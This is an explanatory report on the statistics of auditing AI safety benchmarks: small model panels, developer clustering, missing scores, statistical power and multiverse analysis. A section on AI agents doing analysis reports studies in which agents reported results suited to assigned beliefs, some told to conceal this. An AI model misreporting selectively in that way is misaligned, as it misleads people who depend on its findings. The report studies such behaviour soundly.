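With only seven models, two unrelated scores can easily look related. If there are no ties, Spearman's formula becomes ρ = 1 − Σd²/56, so ρ is at least 0.5 whenever Σd² is 28 or less. Seven models can be ordered in 5,040 ways. *A175929*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), gives a way to count how many orders produce each value of Σd², and 672 orders produce a value of 28 or less. By symmetry, another 672 give a correlation of −0.5 or lower, so 1,344 orders (26.7%) give a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. About 14% give a correlation of at least 0.64 in either direction.

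Wang and colleagues also drew random sets of seven from their 18 models. A quarter of the sets showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, close to the 26.7% expected if the rankings were unrelated, so chance alone could explain the early trade-off.

Some results hold up much better on small panels. Across one panel of 20 models, the correlation between capability and task success differed by 1.00 from the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of ten of these models, the gap always had the same direction and was at least 0.5 in 97% of the draws. These draws can't show whether the gap would hold for models outside the panel.

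Another early result is harder to explain by chance. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU was 0.85 on the first nine models and 0.16 on 20. According to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*, unrelated rankings of nine models have a correlation of at least 0.833, positive or negative, no more than 1% of the time. An auditor who applied the usual significance test to the nine models would have reported a firm link between specificity and general knowledge.

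That test assumes that the nine models are a random sample and that the auditor examined only one correlation. Neither assumption is safe here. Auditors usually start with the models that are easiest to run, and an audit with several benchmarks, metrics and outside measures produces dozens of correlations, some of which will be large by chance. Wang and colleagues also replaced the developers' MMLU scores with their own during the project, so the panel may not be the only thing that changed.

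### Twice as many models

In July 2026 Wang and colleagues added newer models to the part of the audit that needs no tools. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was −0.44 on the original 21 models and −0.16 on the larger panel of 40. Rescaling capability on the larger panel changes the correlation for the original 21 to −0.45. The table splits the larger panel into its parts.

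| Models | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 21 | −0.45 |
| Added in the first stage | 6 | +0.54 |
| Added in the second stage | 13 | +0.01 |
| All added models | 19 | +0.07 |
| Whole panel | 40 | −0.16 |

The correlation between capability and this kind of misbehaviour moved from −0.44 to −0.16 when more models were added, but this change is too uncertain to show that the link has disappeared in newer models. The same 21 models contribute to both figures, so Wang and colleagues allowed for the overlap by resampling the original and added models separately and recalculating both correlations each time. They estimated a change of +0.27, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to +0.78, which is consistent with a large rise, no change or a moderate fall.

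Comparing the original models with only the added ones removes the overlap and gives a bigger gap, from −0.45 to +0.07. But each group is small, and a rough calculation that treats all the models as independent suggests a gap this large would appear about one time in nine if nothing had changed.

Before collecting results for the last 13 of the 40 models, Wang and colleagues also wrote down a prediction that the correlation across all 40 would fall between −0.20 and +0.25, with a 95% interval that excluded −0.44. The estimate of −0.16 is in that range, but its interval, −0.54 to +0.22, includes −0.44. Even the correct part of the prediction is modest evidence, because they already had results for the other 27 models when they made it.

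A different mix of developers doesn't seem to explain the weaker correlation. When Wang and colleagues drew sets of 21 models from the larger panel, with as many from each developer as in the original panel, the median correlation was −0.17. Newer models may behave differently, but this panel is too small to distinguish that from chance.

The correlation between capability and resisting jailbreaks was +0.08 on the original panel of 21 models and +0.34 on the larger panel of 41, where its interval (+0.03 to +0.60) excludes zero. The interval for the change between panels runs from −0.14 to +0.69, which includes zero. An auditor might report only that the association was significant in the larger panel and not in the original, and readers would naturally infer that it had changed. To claim a change, an auditor has to test the difference between the two correlations, because one can be significant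 and the other not even when they are not clearly different.

### Models from the same developer

All these calculations become less certain when models resemble each other. A developer often trains several models on similar data, with similar methods and the same refusal policy. Capability scores also reflect how closely models are related. *PhyloLM* (2024) estimates a "genetic distance" between models from the similarity of their outputs, and used these distances to predict about 48% of the variance in benchmark scores, even for model families left out when fitting the predictor.

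Suppose 20 models come from five developers, four from each, and 70% of the variation in each of two scores lies between developers. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent models divides the number of models by 1 + (m − 1)ab, where m is the number of models per developer and a and b are the two scores' shares of variation between developers. The result is 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.49), so the 20 models provide about as much information on the correlation between the scores as eight independent ones. If each developer's models were identical, the 20 would count as five.

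Leave-one-organisation-out analysis tests whether a result depends on one developer's models. The auditor recalculates the correlation once for each developer, leaving out only that developer's models. The table gives the results for the three main safety scores in the audit by Wang and colleagues.

| Scores compared | Models | Developers | Correlation | Range with one developer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
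| R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent | 21 | 9 | +0.30 | +0.03 to +0.48 |
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm | 18 | 8 | +0.02 | −0.22 to +0.39 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | 19 | 8 | −0.33 | −0.51 to −0.23 |

According to the published scores, the lowest correlation in the middle row (−0.22) comes from leaving out OpenAI's six models, and the highest (+0.39) from leaving out Meta's three. Two of Meta's models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, are among the three safest on AgentHarm but have the two lowest R-Judge specificities, so they pull the correlation down. The near-zero correlation for 18 models therefore depends on which models were compared, as the −0.64 did.

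The correlation between InjecAgent and AgentHarm stays negative whichever developer is left out. A consistent sign doesn't make the correlation statistically significant, which with 19 models would take a magnitude of at least about 0.46. Leaving out one developer at a time shows how much the result depends on each one, but not how much it would vary with a different set of developers.

To estimate that variation, an auditor can resample whole developers, as in the comparison of AgentHarm with jailbreak resistance. Each time a developer is drawn, all of its models are included, and the middle 95% of the recalculated correlations gives the interval. With eight developers, there are only 6,435 distinct combinations, so it is practical to calculate the correlation for every one, as Wang and colleagues did.

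Whether a result looks significant can depend on whether the auditor resamples models or developers. After adjustment for capability, AgentHarm safety is more closely associated with resisting jailbreaks than with avoiding blackmail and leaks, by 0.59. The 95% interval for this gap is +0.07 to +1.10 if the auditor resamples single models, which treats them as independent, but 0.00 to +1.10 if the auditor resamples developers. An auditor using the first interval would report that AgentHarm predicts jailbreak resistance better, while one using the second would call the evidence borderline. Eight developers are too few for a precise interval, so the second result is mainly a reason to be cautious about the first.

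### Inside each developer's range

A pooled correlation, computed on all models at once, mixes differences among one developer's models with differences between developers, and the two can have opposite signs. Suppose that each of two developers has more capable models that are less safe than its weaker ones, but all of one developer's models are more capable and safer than any of the other's. The pooled correlation between capability and safety could then be positive, even though it is negative within each developer's range.

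Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between capability and each safety outcome separately for each of the six developers with at least four models in the expanded panel. The table shows the results.

| Developer | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
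| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Weighted average | +0.26 | −0.14 | |
| Pooled, all developers | +0.34 | −0.16 | 41 and 40 |

The weighted averages are close to the pooled figures, so pooling does not reverse the overall result. But both hide large differences between developers. Among the models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the more capable ones tend to be safer on both outcomes, whereas Mistral's four models rank in exactly opposite orders on capability and on avoiding blackmail and leaks. None of these figures is reliable on its own. Two unrelated rankings of four models match or reverse perfectly one time in 12, so a perfect match or reversal in one of several small groups isn't surprising.

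The evidence that developers differ in their general level of safety is stronger. o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 have similar capability scores, but their safety scores on the misalignment scenarios are 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19. Wang and colleagues adjusted safety for capability on 33 models from seven developers. They estimated that 34% of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks lay between developers, and 57% in resisting jailbreaks. When they left out one developer at a time, the first figure stayed between 27% and 39% and the second between 41% and 69%. They don't claim that the developer causes the difference, partly because MMLU and GPQA may miss abilities that matter in these tests.

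Adding a model from a new developer can change a correlation much more than adding another model from a developer already in the panel. A result based on six OpenAI models and one model from each of three other companies mostly reflects OpenAI's models.

### Models that drop out

Auditors don't fully control their panels, because some models cannot finish some tests. AgentHarm requires a model to call tools in a particular format, and three of the 22 models in the original panel have no valid score. Missing scores shrink the panel and can also make it unrepresentative, because models that fail to produce usable output are often less capable.

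Two of the three, Cohere's Command-R and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, have the capability scores and jailbreak scores needed to compare AgentHarm with jailbreak resistance. Both are also among the four models with the smallest share of valid outputs on InjecAgent, another test that uses tools. This suggests that they have trouble with tools in general, although for Command-R it is unclear from the saved records whether the problem came from the model or from the service that routed the requests.

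An auditor can bound the effect of missing scores without guessing them. Wang and colleagues gave the two models with missing scores every pair of AgentHarm safety scores from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, for a total of 10,201 pairs. For each pair, they recalculated the capability-adjusted correlation between AgentHarm safety and resisting jailbreaks, now on 21 models.

The correlation was +0.72 without the two models. With them included, it ranged from +0.46 to +0.78 across all possible pairs of scores for the two. It was lowest when both scored 0.90 or more. Higher scores make no further difference because Spearman correlation uses only ranks, and at 0.90 both models already rank above the leader, Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.89.

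If both models score 0.90, resampling developers gives a 95% interval from −0.22 to +0.90, whereas the interval without the two models excludes zero. The estimate is positive whatever the missing scores are, but those scores could determine whether an auditor can rule out zero.

This worst case is plausible because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model that can barely use tools would tend to get a high safety score if the benchmark accepted its output. The worst case should therefore be taken seriously when the claim is about the AgentHarm score itself. If the claim is about willingness to do harm, the two models may not belong in the panel, since the test can't separate their willingness from their ability.

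Newer and stronger models can be excluded too. During the expansion, GPT-5 gave valid R-Judge verdicts on only 20.1% of the records, and Kimi-K2.6 and two Nemotron-3 models either left most capability questions without a usable answer or reasoned without stopping. Wang and colleagues attribute these exclusions to incompatibilities between their software and the way they accessed the models. They also excluded MiniMax-M3 from the blackmail and leaking results because its outputs were cut off, which could have made it look safe. An audit can therefore lose weak models on one test and recent reasoning models on another, so that each correlation covers a different group of models.

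### What 18 models can detect

Statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an association that really exists, depends on the number of models and the strength of the association. For a panel of n models, the transformed correlation, ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)), has a standard error of roughly 1/√(n − 3). A study has an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level if the true correlation, once transformed, is about 2.8 times that error. With 18 models, this threshold is 2.8/√15, or 0.72, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.62.

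The table applies the same approximation to other panel sizes. The significance thresholds come from the table by the University of York.

| Models | Smallest observed correlation that is significant | True correlation detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 18 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

To detect a true correlation of 0.4 with 80% power, an auditor would need about 47 independent models, or about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. If the models are related, the auditor would need more. Few developers could supply that many current models, and an auditor who added older ones to reach the number would be studying a different population.

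Small panels also exaggerate the associations they detect. If the true correlation is 0.4, a panel of 18 models will usually not show a significant correlation. When the result is significant, the estimate must be at least 0.47, which is too high. An auditor who publishes only significant correlations will therefore tend to report effects that shrink when somebody tests more models.

Failing to detect an association is weak evidence that none exists. Wang and colleagues detected no link between the safety scores and task success, but the adjusted interval for R-Judge specificity runs from −0.62 to +0.41, and the one for InjecAgent from −0.28 to +0.62. Both intervals include 0.4, and a correlation of that size among equally capable models would be of practical interest. To support a claim of no meaningful association, an auditor would have to set in advance the largest correlation that counts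 as negligible, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

### Strong models, weak models and "agreement"

Makers of a new benchmark often validate it by checking whether its scores correlate highly with those from an established benchmark, but the result also depends on which models they compare. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 50 benchmarks, with results up to January 2024. It found that the choice of models, reference benchmark and correlation measure could each change whether two benchmarks seem to agree.

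When only a few models were compared, the correlation varied across subsets of models with a standard deviation close to 0.25. In Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two answers, while in MT-Bench, a language model grades a set of conversations. Kendall's τ between the two ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models were compared.

How similar the models are also matters. Benchmarks that agree across weak and strong models often disagree about the few at the top, and the top three are almost never the same across benchmarks. Part of the reason is that a wide range of ability raises correlations, as Epoch AI pointed out about models released years apart. If two scores have a correlation of 0.8 across all models, and an auditor keeps only a group whose scores on one test are half as spread out, the correlation falls to about 0.55 under the standard formula for a restricted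 range, although neither benchmark has changed. A correlation computed on everything from small open models to the leaders is therefore of little use for choosing among this month's best models.

The choice of reference benchmark can make a similar difference. AlpacaEval 2, which tests how well models follow instructions, had a correlation of 0.57 with MT-Bench and 0.82 with Chatbot Arena, although many researchers treat those two as measures of similar abilities. The makers of a new benchmark could truthfully report moderate or high agreement depending on which one they chose. Perlitz and colleagues recommend combining all suitable reference benchmarks by averaging each model's win rate, which makes the result less dependent on any one of them. Someone must still judge which benchmarks are suitable. For safety, where benchmarks with the same label often disagree, that judgement may matter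 as much as the choice of a single reference benchmark.

Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, was generally about 0.2 higher than Kendall's τ, which uses only their order, yet researchers have sometimes applied the same cut-off to both. With a cut-off of 0.7, two benchmarks with a Pearson correlation of 0.8 and a τ of 0.6 would count as agreeing by Pearson but not by τ. Perlitz and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed cut-off with a check of how well the new benchmark agrees with the reference, relative to other benchmarks of the same kind.

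They also advise using at least ten models, chosen at random from the full range, and reporting agreement separately for broad and narrow groups of models. Ten models may be enough to confirm a very high correlation, such as the one expected between a benchmark and a shortened version of itself, but they are far too few for most questions about safety benchmarks, where the disputed correlations are often around 0.3. Choosing models at random from the full range is also better suited to testing a claim about models in general than to deciding between two leading models.

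## How can an auditor test whether a conclusion survives other reasonable choices?

An auditor who changes one choice at a time can miss effects that appear only when two choices change together. To test more thoroughly, the auditor can run every reasonable combination and compare the results. The methods for this come mainly from psychology and related fields, where researchers have also measured how much experts disagree when they analyse the same data.

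### Many teams, one dataset

A many-analyst study gives independent teams the same data and the same question. In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players and nine did not. The teams used 21 different sets of control variables. None of the factors examined, which were the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of each analysis, readily explained the spread.

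In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams chose the same workflow. *The Failure of Blobology* reports that the share of teams that confirmed a hypothesis ranged from about 6% to 84%. It also argues that some of this disagreement comes from asking for a yes or a no. Two teams with nearly equal estimates can give opposite answers if the significance threshold falls between their estimates.

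Teams may also disagree because they are answering different questions. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe how Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the red-card study and found much less variation among the analyses that plausibly estimated the same quantity. A safety audit has the same problem if one person measures harm done and another measures refusals.

### Every combination from one analyst

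Many-analyst studies take a great deal of coordination, but a single researcher can run a multiverse analysis, repeating an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and reporting all the results. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method with data from a 2013 study of 275 women. In the original analysis, single women were less religious when they were fertile, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012).

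Steegen and colleagues listed five choices in preparing the data, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile. Where possible, they took the alternatives from earlier papers by the same researchers. This gave 180 combinations, of which 60 were inconsistent, for example because they used one estimate of cycle length to exclude women and another to predict the next period. Of the remaining 120, only seven (about 6%) gave a significant result, close to the 5% expected on average if there were no effect.

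A second study of 502 women was less clear-cut. For attitudes to social issues, 49% of 210 combinations gave a significant result, and most of the variation came from one badly worded answer option, "dating or involved with only one partner". Nearly every combination was significant when the researchers counted women who chose this option as single, and none was when they counted them as being in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed the need to choose how to classify these women and cut the number of combinations to 70.

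Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed a similar method with a standard graph. The researcher sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and marks below each one the choices that produced it, so that a reader can see which options cluster at either end. Finally, the researcher tests the whole curve against chance, for example by shuffling the data to remove any real association, recomputing every estimate, and repeating this many times to see how often a curve as extreme as the real one appears. *Specification curve analysis* (2020) applied the method to three published findings and judged one robust, one weak and one not robust.

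### A procedure for benchmark audits

An auditor can adapt these methods in six steps.

1. State the claim and the result that would overturn it.
2. List the choices behind the result, including software defaults that nobody consciously chose. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, recommend a mix of choices about which data to include, how to measure the construct and which statistics to use.
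3. Remove options that nobody could defend and combinations that contradict themselves. Write down a reason for each removal before seeing any results.
4. Run everything that is left, and record the combinations that fail to run.
5. Show all the results, not only the average or the extremes.
6. Compare the results under each option to find the choice that matters most.

Written reasons are useful because researchers can often defend such choices but rarely have a strong theoretical rationale for them, as Short and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method. They also matter because the method treats every included analysis as correct, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*. The auditor therefore has to repair errors, such as a faulty output limit, before drawing up the list.

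Some choices take more work to test than others. An auditor can test scoring rules on stored answers, but a new prompt requires new output from every model. In that case the auditor should also rerun at least one combination unchanged, because an LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same answers. If models have missing scores, the auditor can report a range for each combination instead of a single figure. Ten choices with three options each produce 59,049 combinations, and an auditor who can't run them all can draw a random sample.

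### Eight results from one audit

In a hypothetical audit, an auditor tests the claim that model P is safer than model Q. Both models attempted the same 2,000 harmful tasks. The auditor will drop the claim if Q leads by more than three points, roughly the margin that could arise from chance in which tasks were selected.

Three choices remain open. The auditor can count a task as safe whenever the model does no harm, or only when it refuses. Either of two judges can grade the answers. The auditor rejected a third in advance because it had flagged many harmless answers in a check against human labels. The auditor can also include or exclude requests for copyrighted text, which make up a quarter of the total.

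| What counts as safe | Judge | Copyright requests | P's lead over Q, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm done | A | In | +9 |
| No harm done | A | Out | +7 |
| No harm done | B | In | +4 |
| No harm done | B | Out | +6 |
| Refusal only | A | In | −5 |
| Refusal only | A | Out | −8 |
| Refusal only | B | In | −11 |
| Refusal only | B | Out | −8 |

P leads in every row of the top half and Q leads in every row of the bottom half. On average, P leads by 6.5 points if doing no harm counts as safe and trails by 8 if only refusal does, a difference of 14.5 points. Changing the judge moves P's average lead by only 3 points.

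Removing the copyright requests doesn't change the average, but only because it lowers P's lead by two or three points with judge A and raises it by two or three with judge B. An auditor who used only judge A would have concluded that these requests favour P.

The claim that P is safer than Q therefore does not hold, but two narrower claims do: P does less harm on these tasks, and Q refuses more of them. P probably fails at many of the harmful tasks it attempts, so a developer who plans to give P better tools should weigh refusals more heavily.

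### What the auditor may claim

The results of such a test usually fit one of four patterns.

| Outcome | Pattern | What the auditor may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Holds throughout | Every result supports the claim, and the sizes are similar | The claim, for the range of choices tested |
| Same direction, different size | Every result points the same way, but some are much larger than others | The direction, with a range instead of one figure |
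| Depends on one identifiable choice | Results agree under each option but conflict between options | A separate claim for each option |
| No stable direction | Results conflict, and no single choice separates them | That the evidence does not settle the question |

Linde and colleagues reanalysed three published studies, one of which had found that helpful children have more friends in class. The 95% interval was above zero in all but five of 324 combinations, so that finding holds in almost all of them.

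Another study had found that news outlets write more about China if their country trades more with it. Linde and colleagues tried 144 combinations of analysis choices. Every estimate was positive, and about two-thirds were larger than the original. Some intervals included zero, mostly when the analysis measured trade by exports and required at least ten keyword matches to count an article as being about China. The results therefore support a positive relationship well but leave its size uncertain. Some combinations also failed to run at first, a kind of problem that published papers seldom mention.

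The finding about the 502 women's attitudes depends on one identifiable choice, as does R-Judge's correlation with general knowledge, which is strong under F1 and almost absent under specificity. However, the choice that changes the results most doesn't always explain them. The classroom study also reported that children befriend others who are about as helpful as they are. This result was significant in 41 of 162 combinations under one measure of similarity and in 6 of 162 under the other. About three-quarters of the results are not significant even under the more favourable measure, so it would be wrong to report that the finding holds whenever researchers use it.

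### Politicians' speeches, analysed 960 ways

The third reanalysis is the closest to a benchmark audit, because some of the measurements came from language models. The original study used a model to label sentences by German politicians for signs of communion, meaning warmth and concern for others, and found more of these signs among politicians from left-leaning parties. The study tried several labelling methods but based this result only on Deepseek-V3, which had the highest F1 on a test set.

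Linde and colleagues varied the labelling method, its settings, the sample of sentences and the statistical model in 960 combinations. Most estimates pointed in the same direction as the original. The labelling method explained part of the variation, with Gemma3 and LLaMA3 giving consistently lower estimates than other methods. Teuken, another language model, left more than half of the sentences without a usable label. These sentences were unevenly spread across parties, so leaving them out could bias the comparison.

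The choice of sample also mattered, as most intervals included zero when the sample was 300 sentences from each of seven parties. But that sample had only 2,100 sentences, compared with 15,000 in the original, and a smaller sample widens the intervals even if the true relationship is the same. Linde and colleagues also left out Deepseek-V3, because outsiders cannot reliably reproduce results from a company-hosted model. Their reanalysis therefore supports the general direction of the finding but does not test how typical the original estimate was.

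### When AI agents do the analysis

AI agents can now run many analyses with little effort, which makes it easier both to test a conclusion and to search for a convenient one. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same data but described opposing beliefs in their instructions. The study covered four questions, including whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. The researchers told the agents to analyse the data rigorously and did not ask for any particular result.

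The two groups of agents still tended to reach opposing conclusions about immigration. The gap between their average estimates was 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views. The human gap is open to some doubt because it comes from 42 teams with a stated position on immigration, whereas *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) found no significant association between researchers' characteristics and their teams' results across 71 teams.

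Reviewing the final reports would not have exposed the problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, or 86%. Three human experts checked each report in a subset of 40, and a majority passed 31 of them, though individual experts often disagreed. The agents' saved work showed that the two groups had nearly identical results after one round, then tried different kinds of analysis, and at the end tended to report results that suited their assigned beliefs.

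Miao and colleagues also pooled the analyses that agents had tried on the immigration question, including those from runs with no assigned belief, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. Analyses that counted all immigrants living in a country were mostly negative, while those that counted new arrivals were more often positive. No single choice fully separated positive from negative results, so this is a case of no stable direction. The middle 95% of estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis, so a reader who saw only one such interval would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

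In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses on three datasets, including the red-card data, using four language models and five sets of instructions. An AI auditor accepted 3,303 of them. One question was whether watching more television news brings people's policy views closer to their stated ideology, and the accepted analyses of it included both positive and negative estimates. Depending on the dataset, agents given the most confirmation-seeking instructions supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents given the most sceptical ones.

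Those instructions were extreme, since they told agents to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis and not to mention this in the report. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. Beliefs alone had a clearer effect in the study by Miao and colleagues, possibly because their agents had to try 100 models before choosing one, which gave them more results to select from. In both studies, the disagreement remained when the researchers specified exactly which quantity to estimate, so different readings of the question cannot explain all of it.

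Agents can also check a published analysis. Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented method for the red-card data and let them make the choices the team had left unstated. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so those choices mattered little. An auditor could test a published benchmark audit in the same way. Miao and colleagues report a cost of about $1.68 per run, so cost is no longer a good reason to skip such a check, at least when the agents work from stored scores.

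### Who decides what counts as reasonable?

An auditor has to choose which options to list, and two careful auditors can choose differently. Rohrer and colleagues describe two groups that applied specification curves to the same three datasets on teenagers. Orben and Przybylski concluded that any link between digital technology and well-being is small. Twenge and colleagues chose other options and found a substantial negative link between social media use and well-being among girls.

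Linde and colleagues recommend that independent experts check the list of options before the analysis starts. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) proposes gathering the options from many researchers instead of one team. Either approach limits one person's influence on the result, but experts who share an assumption may all leave out the same option.

Adding poor options to the list can hide a real effect. Suppose that safety and true capability have a correlation of 0.6, and that an auditor adds a capability test so noisy that its correlation with true capability is only 0.4. The expected correlation between safety and that test is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, which would not be significant on a panel of 18 models. If 20 of 24 combinations use the noisy test, the auditor may find only four significant results and call a real link fragile. Filling the list with options that barely differ is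 the opposite mistake. For example, leaving out a different unremarkable model each time would produce many nearly identical results, which would look like strong support.

Linde and colleagues therefore follow Del Giudice and Gangestad's rule that equally good options belong in the same analysis and clearly worse ones should be left out. If nobody knows which option is better, the auditor should analyse each separately. Applying this rule takes judgement. Linde and colleagues found it hard to decide whether the labelling methods in the speech study were equally good, because that study had already measured some as less accurate.

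Even with a good list, the combinations are not independent, because they reuse the same data. Their number also depends on how finely the auditor divides each choice. In the invented audit, P leads in four of eight results. If the auditor added a third scoring rule that closely resembled "no harm done", P would lead in eight of 12. Its share of wins would rise from 50% to 67% without any new evidence about either model.

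The same caution applies to the m-value that Miao and colleagues propose, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that agents tried. It is twice the share of those analyses that are at least as extreme in the same direction. Of the human results on immigration, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they had been typical of the agents' analyses. That is a reason to ask how researchers chose what to report, but it doesn't mean that those results are wrong, because the methods the agents used most often may not be the best ones.

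Rohrer and colleagues discuss a stricter reading, in which any result from a justified combination of choices remains possible, however rare. Duplicate options do not affect the conclusion under this reading, but a single bad option can overturn a sound one.

Averaging the results can also mislead, because the average can suggest a conclusion that none of the individual results supports. In the invented audit, the mean of the eight leads is −0.75, which suggests that P and Q are about equally safe. But that mean mixes harm done with willingness to refuse, so it doesn't measure either.

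### Choosing one measure in advance

An auditor can instead preregister the audit, which means choosing a primary measure before collecting any data and publishing the plan with a timestamp. This protects against picking whichever result looks best. Suppose a single test fixed in advance has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the auditor runs eight such tests and they are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The chance is usually smaller when the tests share data, but still above 5%.

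Steegen and colleagues point out that preregistration does not make an arbitrary choice less arbitrary. If the auditor of P and Q had preregistered refusals as the only measure, they would have reported that Q is safer, and readers would never have learned that P did less harm. Running all eight combinations reveals this, but it doesn't stop an auditor from choosing which options to include after seeing the results.

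An auditor can combine the two methods by registering a primary measure, a list of alternatives and the result that would overturn the claim. The primary measure should suit the decision the score will inform. For instance, a company that wants to know how much damage its current agent could do might measure harm done, while one that expects the agent to become more capable might measure refusals. If the alternatives disagree with the primary result, that result still holds for what it measures, but the auditor can't extend it to safety in general.

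If Wang and colleagues had registered both the developers' capability scores and their own as alternatives, their switch from one to the other would look less suspicious.

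## What should an audit report about its own sensitivity?

Readers of a published audit cannot tell whether the auditor tried one scoring rule or twenty unless the auditor reports it. The table lists the minimum that an audit should report. The auditor knows all of it by the end of the work, so most of the effort is in writing it down.

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The claim and the decision it should inform | The same score can support one use and mislead in another |
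| The exact metric and the counts behind it | With all four cells of a confusion matrix, a reader can calculate F1, specificity or balanced accuracy |
| The dataset release and the number of items | Two releases with the same name can contain different questions |
| The evaluation code, settings and grader | Each can change a score without any change in the model |
| Who produced each score | Developers and outside groups test differently, and developers gain from high scores |
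| Model versions and test dates | One name, such as "ChatGPT", can cover several models |
| Models and answers left out, with reasons | Exclusions can favour some models and change the panel |
| Every alternative tried, including those that failed to run | A reader can then tell a typical result from a selected one |
| Which conclusions changed | Large changes in scores can leave a conclusion intact, and small ones can reverse it |

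The entries have to be specific. Wang and colleagues identify their copy of R-Judge by its commit, the label of one saved version of the files. Their 21 models all have results for 570 of the 571 records, because DeepSeek-R1 has no result for one.

A list of settings can also omit details that affect the score. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, ran one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on TruthfulQA with three widely used evaluation packages. Each run used the same nominal settings, with no worked examples, no randomness and 300 questions. The scores were 46.0%, 61.7% and 67.7%. One package compares the probabilities of full answers while another compares those of the letters A to D, and the packages may also have drawn different questions. A report therefore has to name the package and its version as well as the temperature.

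The alternatives an audit reports should include any that weakened a promising result. On 18 models, R-Judge specificity had an adjusted correlation of +0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. When Wang and colleagues included five newer models and every older one with the necessary scores, the correlation fell to +0.23 on 25 models. This was below the 0.30 threshold they had set for continuing, so they ran R-Judge on no further models, and they reported the whole sequence.

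### From a result to a supported claim

Wang and colleagues also include a result map, a table that lists each main result with its score, models and uncertainty, and the claim it supports. These are four of its eight rows, slightly reworded.

| Result | Score | Models | Uncertainty | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant answer beats real models | R-Judge F1 | 21 | None from sampling, since a formula gives the constant answer's score | F1 alone does not show that a model can tell safe records from unsafe ones |
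| Benchmarks rank models differently | R-Judge specificity, InjecAgent, AgentHarm | 18 | Resampling of items | One of these scores cannot replace another in a ranking |
| Safety scores and task success | The same three, adjusted for capability | 19–20 | Wide intervals | No association detected, which is not evidence that none exists |
| AgentDojo | Resistance to planted instructions | 5 | Too few models to estimate | A case study only |

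The map makes it harder to quote a result without its limits, because each row gives both the number of models and the permitted claim. It also shows that the results differ in strength, from the first, which follows almost entirely from arithmetic, to the last, which can hardly support a general claim.

The map has a row about R-Judge's dependence on its metric, but no column for the alternatives that would change each result. An auditor who copies the format could usefully add one.

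The map can also guide the wording of a claim. Suppose a draft contains this sentence:

> AgentHarm predicts how safe a model is, regardless of its capability.

The evidence supports something narrower:

> Among 19 models from 2024 and 2025 that could run AgentHarm's tools, those that completed less of its harmful work also tended to resist three published jailbreak templates better, after adjustment for MMLU and GPQA scores (Spearman correlation +0.72; 95% interval +0.17 to +0.97, from resampling developers). The interval would include zero if the two models without AgentHarm scores had both scored 0.90.

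The second version replaces "safe" with the behaviour the tests measured and "capability" with the two tests that stood in for it. It also drops "predicts", a word that suggests someone has checked the relationship on new models. An abstract has less room, but "AgentHarm scores tracked jailbreak resistance in 19 models from 2024–25" is accurate and shorter than many overstated claims.

### Formats that already exist

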